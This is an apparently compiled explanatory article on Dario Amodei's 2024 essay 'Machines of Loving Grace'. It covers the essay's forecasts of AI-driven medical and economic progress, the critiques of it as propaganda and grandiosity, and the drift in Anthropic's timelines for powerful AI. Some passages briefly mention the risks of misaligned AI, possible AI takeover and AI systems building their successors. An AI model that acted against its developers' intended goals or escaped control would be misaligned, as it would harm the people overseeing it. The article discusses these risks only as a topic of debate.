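# "Machines of Loving Grace" in Anthropic's strategy and public communications

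## What does the essay say, and what kind of company published it?

*Machines of Loving Grace* is a long essay on the possible benefits of artificial intelligence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published it on his website in October 2024, taking the title from a poem by Richard Brautigan. Amodei describes how AI systems more capable than human experts could, if everything goes right, defeat most diseases, lift billions of people out of poverty and help renew liberal democracy, all within five to ten years of their arrival. Anthropic builds AI systems of this kind, and until then it had written mostly about their dangers. The company later used the essay's language in its policy documents, and Amodei still cited the same benefits in November 2026, when he argued for slowing AI development.

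### Amodei and Anthropic

Amodei came to AI from biology. He took a first degree in physics and then a doctorate at Princeton. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei, PhD*, his work there included modelling neural circuits and developing new devices for recording from cells. As a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford's medical school, he used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, to study the proteins in cells and look for markers of cancer. In late 2014 he joined the Chinese internet company Baidu to work on speech recognition. He then moved to Google and later to OpenAI, where, according to his online biography, he led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he changed fields because he had hoped to find treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected his family,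 and became convinced that AI would eventually be the most effective way to do it.

Anthropic develops and sells Claude, a family of AI models that competes with those of OpenAI and Google. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose, and it has long warned that the technology it sells could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company builds "frontier" models (the most capable of their day) despite this risk. The company argued that the most serious safety problems may arise only in systems near human level and that some safety techniques work only on large models, so researchers who stay far behind the frontier cannot study what matters most. It acknowledged that such safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous systems. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in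 the spring of 2022 but kept it for research, and began to release it only when rivals' public systems had nearly caught up.

Safety research at one company does little about other companies' models, so Amodei also relies on a theory he calls the race to the top, in which a successful, careful company can push its competitors to adopt its safety practices. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, an interview from soon after the essay, he gave the example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Anthropic put one of its early teams on the subject and published the results for three or four years with no commercial use for them. The work often attracted recruits, and Amodei asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic. Other companies then started interpretability teams, in some cases, he thinks, because nobody wants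 to look like the irresponsible one. Amodei concedes that a company has more influence on the others when it leads, but that leading also accelerates the field. The evidence for this influence is largely his own recollection, and rival labs may have had other reasons to take up interpretability.

### What Anthropic had said before

The *Core views* post, from March 2023, shows how much more Anthropic said about AI's risks than its benefits. Anthropic sorted possible futures by how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control such systems, and Anthropic's job is to collect the evidence and warn people. The post mentions benefits only in passing. Even for the optimistic scenario, it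 says only that safety work would bring forward AI's "genuinely beneficial uses", without describing them.

Four months later Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Senate subcommittee that he would spend most of his time on risks. He warned that within two to three years AI might supply the missing steps in making biological weapons. He also said that strict safety tests could slow AI development substantially, which "may be a necessary outcome". He then raised what he called the obvious question of why anyone with such fears would build the technology. He gave three answers: the benefits would be profound, American restraint would hand the technology to adversaries, and the best remedies for AI's dangers often involve powerful AI themselves. One sentence in the six pages lists specific benefits: education, cheaper energy, more efficient government and treatments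 for diseases such as cancer.

Amodei's spoken testimony was no fuller. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of the hearing, he mentions medical research and education, says he would not have founded Anthropic if he didn't believe the benefits could outweigh the risks, and turns to bioweapons. The press had already formed its own view of the company. Axios, in *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023), introduced Anthropic as slow to release products and repeated a New York Times description of it as the "White-Hot Center of AI Doomerism".

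### The definition of powerful AI

The 2024 essay reverses those proportions, and Amodei begins the argument by fixing what kind of AI he has in mind. He avoids the common term AGI, for artificial general intelligence, because he finds it imprecise and loaded with hype. Amodei prefers "powerful AI", and gives it these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and produce difficult software from scratch. By intelligence Amodei means a general ability to solve problems, and he grants in a footnote that researchers dispute whether any single such ability exists.
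- It has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, more skilfully than the most capable humans.
- It works on its own. Someone can hand it a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it goes away and does it as a good employee would, asking for clarification where necessary.
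- It has no body, but it can control existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design new ones for itself.
- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei took the speed from the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty.
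- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, with some groups perhaps given extra training for particular jobs.

His summary is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The word "country" matters as much as "geniuses", because the forecasts that follow depend on a large population of researchers working in parallel. Amodei repeated this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 companion essay on AI's dangers, and used it as the starting point there too.

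### A forecast with two conditions

Amodei attaches two conditions to all his predictions. The first is that things go right, meaning that neither misuse nor loss of control derails the outcome. The second is that powerful AI already exists. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, but he set that question aside and asked what would happen in the 5 to 10 years afterwards. These conditions make the forecast hard to refute, because slow medical progress before powerful AI arrives does not count against it, and a bad decade afterwards might only show that things had not gone right. Amodei calls the essay's contents guesses, though he hopes educated ones, and thinks most of the details could turn out wrong.

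Amodei's forecast falls between two views that he rejects. The first is that a superior intelligence would improve itself and transform the world in seconds or days. The second is that a shortage of data and social friction would limit progress so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. Amodei instead considers what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, an idea adapted from economics. For any task, he asks how much being smarter helps, and how soon. Extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

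He lists five things besides intelligence that can be in short supply or stand in the way. The outside world moves at its own speed, and cells and animals will not grow faster for a more intelligent scientist. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where theorists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even enormous computing power extends a prediction only slightly. Humans add constraints through laws, habits, government behaviour and clinical trial rules, and an AI with good values would not break them. The last constraint is physical law, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that a computation needs.

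Amodei expects these limits, apart from the physical laws, to restrict progress heavily at first and less over time. An AI might, for example, invent a laboratory method that replaces a slow animal experiment, or help improve the trial system. The human constraints are harder to judge. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called drug development too slow and too conservative, but said that some of the rules protect people and that it is hard to tell which. These limits are also why he is fairly relaxed about AI that builds better AI. He thinks this will probably happen, but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit its effect on the rest of science.

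### The compressed 21st century

Amodei works through the argument using biology. He claims that more than half of all progress in the field comes from a tiny number of discoveries, about one a year, most of them tools for measuring living systems or intervening in them. His examples include the gene-editing technique CRISPR, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and therapies that reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He then makes what he calls the crucial claim, that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more.

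He offers several reasons. The same few people often make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects were often small and unpromising at the start, so lack of money was not what limited progress. Many of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so a large workforce could pursue them at the same time. These points are reasonable but rest on well-known successes seen in hindsight, and Amodei does not compare those successes with ideas that looked just as good and failed.

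At ten major discoveries a year, 5 years would produce 50 and 10 years would produce 100, which would take 50 and 100 years at the present rate. This is the basis for the "compressed 21st century", in which biology and medicine make a century's progress in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. Amodei's estimate assumes that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows from" these discoveries. If the discoveries instead accounted for half of progress, and the other half continued at today's pace, a tenfold rate of discovery would speed up overall progress only 5.5 times. That would give about 27 to 55 years of progress in the same period. A reader who doubts Amodei's assumption would expect a result nearer this lower range.

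Amodei is "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in 1 year, yet open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10. The second scenario is at least as fast on average, so his doubt is about the short deadline rather than the speed. Some steps in research take a fixed time and have to happen in order. Researchers must build the microscope before they can use it, wait for the animals in an experiment, learn from the result and try again. If every line of research needs a few rounds of experiment that nobody can hurry, almost nothing will finish in the first year, but many lines can finish in parallel over ten years.

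Slow clinical trials are an obvious objection to this timeline, but Amodei argues that much of the delay comes from weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, so researchers need a huge study to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. Trials go faster when a treatment clearly works. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in 9 months, and Amodei thinks 2 would have been enough. If each drug takes about a year, with many drugs in trials at once and a few attempts at each, the work fits within his timeline. He expects the results to include the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, the end of most cancer, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. The lifespan figure extends a 20th-century trend, in which life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75, though he admits that slowing ageing is a different problem from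 preventing early deaths.

### Five areas

Health is the first of five areas in the essay, and Amodei becomes less confident as the topics depend less on laboratory science. He applies the same reasoning to mental illness and expects most of it to be cured on the same schedule. He is "not as confident" about poverty, because economies involve corruption, weak institutions and people's choices. He hopes perhaps half of the health benefits will reach even the poorest countries within the same period, but calls 20% annual growth in the developing world a "dream scenario". He turns next to peace and governance, where he sees no strong reason to think that AI inherently favours democracy, since it could also improve propaganda and surveillance. He thinks a good outcome depends on democracies gaining the lead in powerful AI through what he calls an "entente strategy". On work, the last area, he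 thinks people can find meaning without being the best at anything, but expects the present economic system to stop making sense eventually, once AI is cheap and good at nearly everything. He mentions a universal basic income as perhaps a small part of the solution, and explains that the section is brief because he has no clear answers.

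## Why did Amodei write about benefits after giving reasons not to?

Near the start of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gives four reasons why he and Anthropic have said so little about the benefits of AI, and adds that they will probably keep talking a lot about risks. He still goes on to describe the benefits at great length.

### Four reasons for saying little

Amodei's main reason for not writing about benefits was leverage. He thinks market forces will drive the development of AI and deliver many of its benefits whatever Anthropic does, while the size of the risks depends heavily on what people choose to do. If drug companies will pay for an AI that finds better drugs, somebody will build one, and another speech about cures will change little. Nobody pays in the same way to stop a stranger from making a bioweapon, so extra effort there may change the outcome. The argument is about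 how much difference Anthropic can make, so someone can accept it and still believe AI's benefits will be enormous.

The leverage argument works better for some benefits than for others. Amodei writes that "many (not all)" of them seem inevitable, and the exceptions are large. In his section on poverty, he argues that poor countries will share in the gains only if AI companies and rich governments both act, and he says that the fast growth he hopes for there will not happen by default. These benefits depend on human choices just as the risks do, so by the same argument they deserve some of Anthropic's attention too.

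Amodei also gives as a reason that AI companies that praise AI can come across as propagandists, or seem to be distracting people from its dangers. He objects on principle too, because he thinks it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", investors' slang for promoting what you already own.

Amodei also wants to avoid grandiosity. He says many AI company leaders and public figures on AI risk talk as if it were their personal mission to bring about the world after powerful AI, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thinks it is dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own, and dangerous to treat practical technological goals as religious ones. He does not explain the second danger, but one plausible reading is that people can weigh a practical goal against its drawbacks and drop it if it fails, which is much harder to do with a promise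 of salvation.

Finally, he wants to avoid the tone of science fiction. The few people who discuss radical AI futures often fill them with uploaded minds and space travel. Amodei thinks this style makes serious claims feel unreal and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable, which puts most people off. He does not call the technologies themselves impossible.

### Why he wrote it anyway

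One motive, which appears in the essay's first paragraph, was to correct people who thought Amodei was a "doomer", someone who expects AI to be mostly bad or dangerous, because he talked so much about risks. He also thought fear alone does not motivate people enough. They need "something we're fighting for", an outcome that leaves everyone better off and gives them a reason to put their quarrels aside.

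Amodei was more explicit a month later, in his November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He repeated the leverage argument, calling the market a "very healthy organism" that would produce the benefits by itself. Then he named a flaw in the argument: "If you only talk about risks, your brain only thinks about risks." In his view, people who hear only about risks forget why they are worth overcoming, even if it is sensible to work mainly on risks. He said this was maybe a change in how he talked about the risks, not in how seriously he took them.

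So Amodei still thought the leverage argument should guide Anthropic's work, but no longer thought it should determine everything he said as chief executive. These positions are compatible because an essay takes far fewer resources than a research programme and might change what other people want from AI. His claim about psychology is plausible, though his only evidence for it was his own impression.

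Amodei also told Fridman that nobody else was describing AI's benefits well. Investors and AI companies praised them constantly but rarely got specific, and enthusiasts on Twitter posted pictures of gleaming cities and urged everyone to go faster. He thought a detailed account from someone on "the risk side" could show that the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, was a distraction. In his view, the more important disagreement may be over whether AI is moving fast. Anyone who thinks it is has reason to take both the benefits and the dangers more seriously.

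Amodei gave a more personal explanation in a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). His father died in 2006 after a long illness, around the time Amodei was starting out in theoretical physics at Princeton. Within three or four years of his death, the cure rate for the disease rose from 50% to roughly 95%. Amodei said the death helped turn him towards biology and is why he gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down. He claimed that he and Anthropic often describe the benefits better than people who call themselves optimists, and said that valuing those benefits obliges him to warn about whatever could prevent them. He also said that if models advanced by a few years while safety techniques stayed where they were, he would argue for slowing down "a lot".

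### Are risks the only obstacle?

Amodei claims in the essay that the risks are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. If "risks" means people misusing AI or losing control of it, much of the essay contradicts this claim. He names slow experiments and clinical trial rules as limits on progress. In poor countries, he writes, corruption worsens poverty and poverty leads to more corruption. He also writes that some people will distrust treatments that work and some governments will be sceptical of economic advice from an AI. All of these could keep the benefits from people even if AI never did any harm.

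Slow experiments and trials only delay cures, and Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years already allows for that delay. The claim therefore holds fairly well for medical discovery on his assumptions, under which powerful AI and enough time will produce the cures unless some catastrophe intervenes. It is too strong for poverty, where he is hopeful but says that success "is not guaranteed". It fails for democracy, because the world could avoid every AI disaster and still be full of autocracies. Amodei sees no structural reason for AI to favour democracy and calls the triumph of liberal democracy "perhaps not even likely".

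The claim would be true if corruption, autocracy and unequal access to medicine counted as risks, but only because "risks" would then mean everything that might go wrong. The claim would also no longer explain why Anthropic should concentrate on the particular dangers it studies.

Amodei made a similar distinction in a 2026 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, transcribed in Sozai's *Anthropic's CEO*. He said that AI inherently favours curing disease and economic growth but may not inherently favour liberty. He sounded surer about growth than he had in the essay, but thought that distributing the gains might become the hard part.

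A further problem with treating risks as a barrier in front of the benefits is that both come from the same abilities. The writer Erik Davis (2026), in a newsletter post also called *Machines of Loving Grace*, argues that if AI makes cancer research 10 or 100 times better, it will do the same for scams, surveillance and weapons. He cannot imagine the benefits winning. This expectation doesn't show that the harms must be larger, since defences could improve too. But his point about shared abilities suggests that society will have to manage the dangers for as long as it enjoys the benefits.

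In 2024 Amodei told Lex Fridman that humanity had to get through a series of risks to reach great things on the other side. At the end of a later interview, Ross Douthat read him the last lines of Richard Brautigan's poem, in which people live "all watched over by machines of loving grace", and said they sounded like a dystopia with benevolent machines in charge. Amodei replied that he had known the poem was ambiguous and that some people read it as ironic. He then wondered whether the distance between the good ending and some of the subtly bad ones might be "relatively small", even at a fairly late stage. If good and bad futures look alike for a long time, a detailed description of the good one would help people tell which they are heading for. That is arguably a better reason for writing the essay than keeping up morale.

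### The charge of propaganda

Many readers thought the essay was the kind of promotion that Amodei said he wanted to avoid. Three days after it came out, Riley (2024), in *Techno-optimism as digital eugenics*, called it the newest "techno-optimist" manifesto from Silicon Valley. Davis later satirised the range of reactions. In his list, some people saw the baldest AI hype yet, some saw "ass-covering" for investors who disliked Anthropic's reputation for hand-wringing, some took it for applied science fiction, and some found it almost as frightening as the usual predictions of doom. Because the list is satire, it is not evidence that any of these reactions was right.

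The essay's timing gives some circumstantial support to the suspicion about investors, but does not show why Amodei wrote it. Sherwood News' *Another AI manifesto just dropped* (2024) noted the week after publication that Anthropic was reportedly worth about $15 billion and was seeking a funding round that would roughly double that. Amodei's prediction that AI would defeat most diseases may have helped Anthropic raise money. But investors also had plainer reasons to be interested, since by his account Anthropic's revenue grew from $100 million to $1 billion during 2024. And an essay meant only to reassure them would probably not have dwelt on how AI could help autocrats, or on the possibility that most people will one day have nothing to contribute to the economy.

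Amodei's later use of the essay is better evidence that he was promoting his company's financial interests. In the Kantrowitz interview, as The Singju Post records, he cited it while explaining why Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. He said that if a model improved from an undergraduate's level in biochemistry to a graduate student's, perhaps 1% of consumers would care, but a company like Pfizer might pay ten times more. He argued that selling to businesses therefore gives Anthropic a stronger incentive to improve its models and deliver the applications he had written about, so that its sales also advance the essay's vision.

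He may well believe this, and the story about his father suggests that his interest in cures began long before the company. That doesn't clear him of the charge, though, because people often sincerely promote what they own. A better defence is that he warned only against spending too much time on such promotion, and one long essay on benefits among years of warnings is arguably not too much.

A harder objection for Amodei is that talk about risks can be promotional too. A climate reporter makes this argument in The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* (June 2026), which never mentions the 2024 essay. On this view, AI executives have a business reason to talk about utopia and catastrophe and to avoid the middle ground, where AI automates many office jobs, contributes to some medical breakthroughs and helps scammers. Both extremes make the product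 seem awe-inspiring and its makers seem like the only people who understand it well enough to say how governments should regulate it. The reporter compares this to oil companies that announced climate plans while lobbying against rules they disliked, but allows that Amodei may believe his warnings.

If this is right, Amodei was wrong to think that he could avoid advertising by talking about risks instead of benefits. He had already given Kantrowitz a partial reply, saying that US officials and the heads of much larger companies had attacked him for supporting controls on chip exports to China and opposing a moratorium on AI regulation. These attacks make it less likely that his warnings are purely marketing. But a warning can anger the government and still impress customers, so the attacks do not rule out a commercial benefit.

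### The charge of grandiosity

Sherwood News complained that Amodei warns his peers about sounding grandiose and then "proceeds to do that exact thing". It said he writes as if the only thing missing throughout history had been processing power. Riley began laughing at the passage on "escape velocity", the idea that lifespans might rise fast enough for most people alive today to live as long as they want. Riley also noted that Amodei covers the practical limits briefly before spending some 10,000 words on benefits, and that the AI models of the time failed at simple counting tasks.

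Riley's point about the models soon became outdated. In July 2025, Amodei told Kantrowitz that scores on SWE-bench, a test of real software engineering tasks, had risen from about 3% to more than 70% in 18 months. This progress does not address the complaint about scale, because better programming does not make a lifespan of 150 years more likely to arrive on schedule.

But Amodei never promised to keep his predictions small, and he openly calls them radical. By grandiosity he meant acting like a prophet and treating technology as a religion. He mostly avoids the first. He says little about Anthropic's part in the future he describes, asks for a group of experts to write a better version of the essay, and speaks of having "some small role" in making that future real. He is less successful at avoiding the second. He expects many people to be moved to tears when they see it all come true, and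 near the end he calls the vision "a thing of transcendent beauty". He also closes with a discussion of a science fiction novel by Iain M. Banks, and admits in a footnote that this breaks his own rule.

Amodei's account of the technology is more restrained than the New Republic headline suggests. He told Douthat that he doubts a "machine God" would achieve much more than 100 million human-genius-level AIs would, because the same practical limits would slow both. But he added that AI would be the biggest thing ever to happen to humanity.

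Amodei's other defence is that he hedged, both in the essay and afterwards. He told Fridman that he might be spectacularly wrong about all of it. He told Douthat that the spirit of the essay was "let's dream", and that he did not know how likely the dream was. These admissions make it hard to accuse him of false certainty, but they also leave readers to work out which passages are forecasts and which are encouragement. He presents his growth target for poor countries as a dream and the compressed 21st century as what he expects.

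### The charge of silence about misalignment

The people most worried about AI had nearly the opposite complaint. Critics on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a central topic, objected that the essay takes alignment for granted. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The critics said Amodei assumes a solution cheap enough for nearly every developer to adopt.

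Amodei says he is assuming that the AI is aligned, since with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks". But he doesn't say how long alignment might take. His 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI exists, whether or not anyone has shown that it is safe to use. If developers needed three years of testing before they could trust it to run laboratories, a five-year timetable would have only two years left. The vision therefore depends on alignment being both possible and fairly quick, and he doesn't argue that it will be quick.

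The critics also objected that Amodei had written a long, readable account of the benefits for the public, while they knew of nothing comparable from Anthropic on human extinction. One critic reported that the word "extinction" appeared nowhere on Anthropic's website or on Amodei's. Anthropic and Amodei preferred "catastrophic", which can also describe a far smaller disaster. Others replied that Amodei had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI in 2023 and had raised the danger in his written testimony to the Senate. Those are real counterexamples, but they probably reached far fewer readers than a popular essay would.

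Amodei's later statements answer much of this. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which doubts whether society is mature enough for the power it is about to gain. Kahn (2026) puts its length at 20,000 words, while Sherwood News put the essay on benefits at 14,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes at length about AI risk, called it "a mild positive update on Anthropic" in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, while finding it consistent with what Amodei had said before. In a June 2026 post about regulation, quoted by The New Republic, Amodei wrote that the risks "could even threaten humanity itself". Nobody can now fairly say that he avoids discussing the risks, though he published his fuller account of them 15 months after his account of the benefits.

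Amodei and some of his critics still disagree about how likely the worst outcome is. Amodei told Kantrowitz that AI may endanger humanity as a whole, but he dismissed as "gobbledygook" the arguments of people who say they know it cannot be made safe. In the Douthat interview, he called control of AI a "complex engineering problem" and predicted that something would go wrong with someone's system, "hopefully not ours". Critics who think an AI takeover is very likely object to his calling such views doomerism. They can believe this without claiming to have proved that safety is impossible, so his reply to Kantrowitz does not address their view.

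## Did the essay forecast powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027?

*Machines of Loving Grace* did not forecast powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei wrote that it "could come as early as 2026" but that there were "ways it could take much longer", and he set the question of timing aside. The firmer forecast came from Anthropic, which credited it to the essay five months later.

On 6 March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) its recommendations for a national AI Action Plan. In them, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic used stronger terms when it announced the submission on its website, writing that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The company attributed this to Amodei's essay, which contains no such sentence. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher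 at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out the mismatch in a footnote to *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which Redwood published in November 2025.

The error may have come from carelessly shortening the submission, where the sentence with the date comes just before one that refers readers to Amodei's essay for a fuller discussion. Merging the two could have credited the date to the essay. The announcement also changed "could" to "expect" and narrowed "2027" to "early 2027".

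### What kind of date is it?

A forecast can give an earliest plausible date, an expected date or a deadline. Suppose a forecaster thinks powerful AI has a 15% chance of arriving by early 2027, a 50% chance by 2031 and a 95% chance by 2040. Early 2027 is then the earliest plausible date, 2031 is the expected date and 2040 is the deadline.

A government would use each of these dates differently. An earliest plausible date is a reason to take cheap precautions now, such as hiring people who can test AI models. Officials might schedule large commitments around an expected date, and they should finish preparing well before a deadline. If they mistook this forecaster's 2027 for an expected date, they would plan for powerful AI four years too soon, and might stop trusting such warnings when it didn't arrive. An earliest plausible date is also much harder to prove wrong, because a forecaster could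 still defend "could arrive by 2027" if powerful AI arrived in 2040.

The OSTP submission also contains a deadline. In its introduction, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means before late January 2029. Greenblatt took this to imply a probability of perhaps 80%. Only a month earlier, in a statement on the AI Action Summit in Paris, Anthropic had said "almost certainly" and given 2030 as the limit. The new deadline was almost two years earlier and had no such qualifier. Anthropic cited its new Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code as further evidence that powerful AI would arrive soon, but it did not explain the change.

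### The forecasts in order

Amodei and his colleagues also gave dates elsewhere. Amodei discussed timing on the Lex Fridman Podcast and in a January 2025 essay, quoted by 404 Media, about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, gave a date to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June 2025, in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025). The committee's transcript of the hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), includes his spoken answers. Amodei discussed timing again in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 and in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay on regulation that contains the latest forecast in the table.

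| Date | Source | Wording | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | "as early as 2026", or "much longer" | Earliest plausible |
| November 2024 | Lex Fridman Podcast | The trend "does make you think that we'll get there by 2026 or 2027" | Expected, if the trend continues |
| January 2025 | Amodei on DeepSeek, in 404 Media | "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | Expected |
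| February 2025 | Anthropic, Paris statement | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)" | Earliest plausible, and a deadline |
| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic, OSTP submission | "as soon as late 2026 or 2027"; "will be built during this Administration" | Earliest plausible, and a deadline |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, web announcement | "we expect", "late 2026 or early 2027" | Expected |
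| 25 June 2025 | Clark, written testimony | "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" | Earliest plausible |
| 25 June 2025 | Clark's answers, in House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | "End of 2026 is when we expect truly transformative technology"; "single-digit years" | Expected, and a loose deadline |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | "as little as 1–2 years away", or "considerably further out" | Earliest plausible |
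| June 2026 | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Likely if scaling laws hold "for only a year or two longer" | Expected, if the trend continues |

The announcement misquoted the essay, but its forecast was close to Amodei's view by then. Two months earlier he had called 2026 or 2027 the most likely time for AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. That is a lower standard than matching a Nobel Prize winner, so the forecasts are not quite the same. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Amodei wrote with an air of authority about something nobody knows.

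Clark's testimony to Congress shows how loosely the company used these phrases. He said in his prepared statement that powerful AI "could be buildable" by early 2027. When a congressman asked about a moratorium on state AI laws, Clark said that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026 and that a federal framework was therefore necessary. He later told another congressman that very powerful systems would come in "single-digit years", which could mean as late as 2034. He used both the firmest and the vaguest wording to argue that Congress had little time, so the variation looks more like imprecision than deliberate exaggeration.

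In January 2026 Amodei again attributed a date to his 2024 essay, writing that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, "as I wrote" there. This is fairer than the 2025 announcement because he kept the warning that it could take much longer. But one to two years from October 2024 meant late 2025 to late 2026, while one to two years from January 2026 meant 2027 or the start of 2028. His expected date also slipped by about a year. In January 2025 it was 2026 or 2027, and by June 2026 it was roughly mid-2027 to mid-2028. Some slippage is normal in forecasting, and Amodei was now applying the stricter definition, but he did not draw attention to the change.

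Some journalists also dropped Amodei's hedges. He had written that there was a "decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years and a "very strong chance" in the next few. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Amodei, AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* wrote of his "strong belief" in a country of geniuses within a year or two. Semafor kept the "could".

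### A shorter definition

Anthropic also changed what it was forecasting. The essay defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while the Anthropic submission requires only abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel winners. The essay also describes a system that uses a computer more skilfully than the most capable humans in the world, but the submission requires only that it can use one. The submission omits two abilities included in the essay, proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels.

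The largest omission is the millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Anthropic's submission kept the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which implies a large population, but the announcement left it out. A single system as good as one Nobel winner would satisfy the announcement's list but would not produce the essay's "compressed 21st century". A government reader who followed the reference to the essay would find predictions about a much more powerful technology than the one the list describes.

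### Amodei's reasons

Amodei mainly relies on scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers increase their size, training data and computing power. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he first noticed this at Baidu, where speech recognition models kept getting better as he made them bigger and trained them for longer. He compared scaling to a chemical reaction, which stops if any ingredient runs out. In 2020 he and his colleagues documented the pattern for language models, and then for images, video and mathematics.

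Amodei based his dates on trends in model ability and spending. He roughly estimated that models had taken about a year to go from the level of a high school student to that of an undergraduate, and about another year to reach the level of a beginning PhD student. Anthropic's latest model at the time scored about 50% on SWE-bench, and he expected about 90% within another year. He also expected companies to go from spending about $1 billion on a model to building $100 billion computing clusters by 2027.

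Amodei considered what might end the trend. Developers could run out of good data, need a new design, or find that bigger models had stopped improving for reasons nobody understood. He thought each of these unlikely, partly because models can generate their own training data, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. But he admitted that he had "nothing but inductive inference" to show that the next two years would resemble the last ten, and he could still imagine worlds where powerful AI doesn't arrive for 100 years.

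By January 2026, Amodei had another reason to expect powerful AI soon. AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, which helped the company build its next models faster, and he thought one generation of AI might be able to build the next by itself within one to two years. In September, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next models.

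In 2025 Amodei made a related forecast, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. According to Redwood Research, this had probably not come true by that autumn. In January 2026 Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, so the forecast came true at his own company a few months late. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of productivity. Greenblatt noted that Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of only 20 to 40% at a time when AI was probably already writing most of their code.

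### A sceptic's timetable

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He is a useful critic because he takes powerful AI seriously. He thought it was more likely than not to arrive within ten years, and he gave Anthropic some credit for committing to a date.

To make the forecast testable, he first inferred from the essay's definition that powerful AI should be able to do essentially all AI research without human help, nearly all the remote work at a typical laboratory or company in most scientific fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He will consider the forecast false if AI is obviously incapable of all three at the start of July 2027.

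He then worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to work out what would have to happen in 2026. He started from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, and compressed its timetable to about 60% of its length. On this schedule, by March 2026 AI would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a person a day. It would usually succeed at two-week tasks by June and at tasks of many months by September, and it would do virtually all research engineering by December. He expected progress to be three or four times slower, so that AI in December 2026 would be roughly where the schedule put it in March.

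His main evidence came from METR, which measures how long a task can be, in skilled human time, before an AI's success rate falls to 50%. The trend pointed to tasks of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, far too short for AI to replace an engineering department. He also doubted that AI's help with coding would speed up progress enough to close the gap. Progress depends on computing power and other research work as well as engineering, so making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. AI has also often taken more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating the best.

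The objection he found most persuasive was that AI could barely do independent software work 18 months earlier. Someone who had watched it become fairly good in that time could reasonably expect it to get the rest of the way in another 18 months, and might distrust a trend line based on so short a history.

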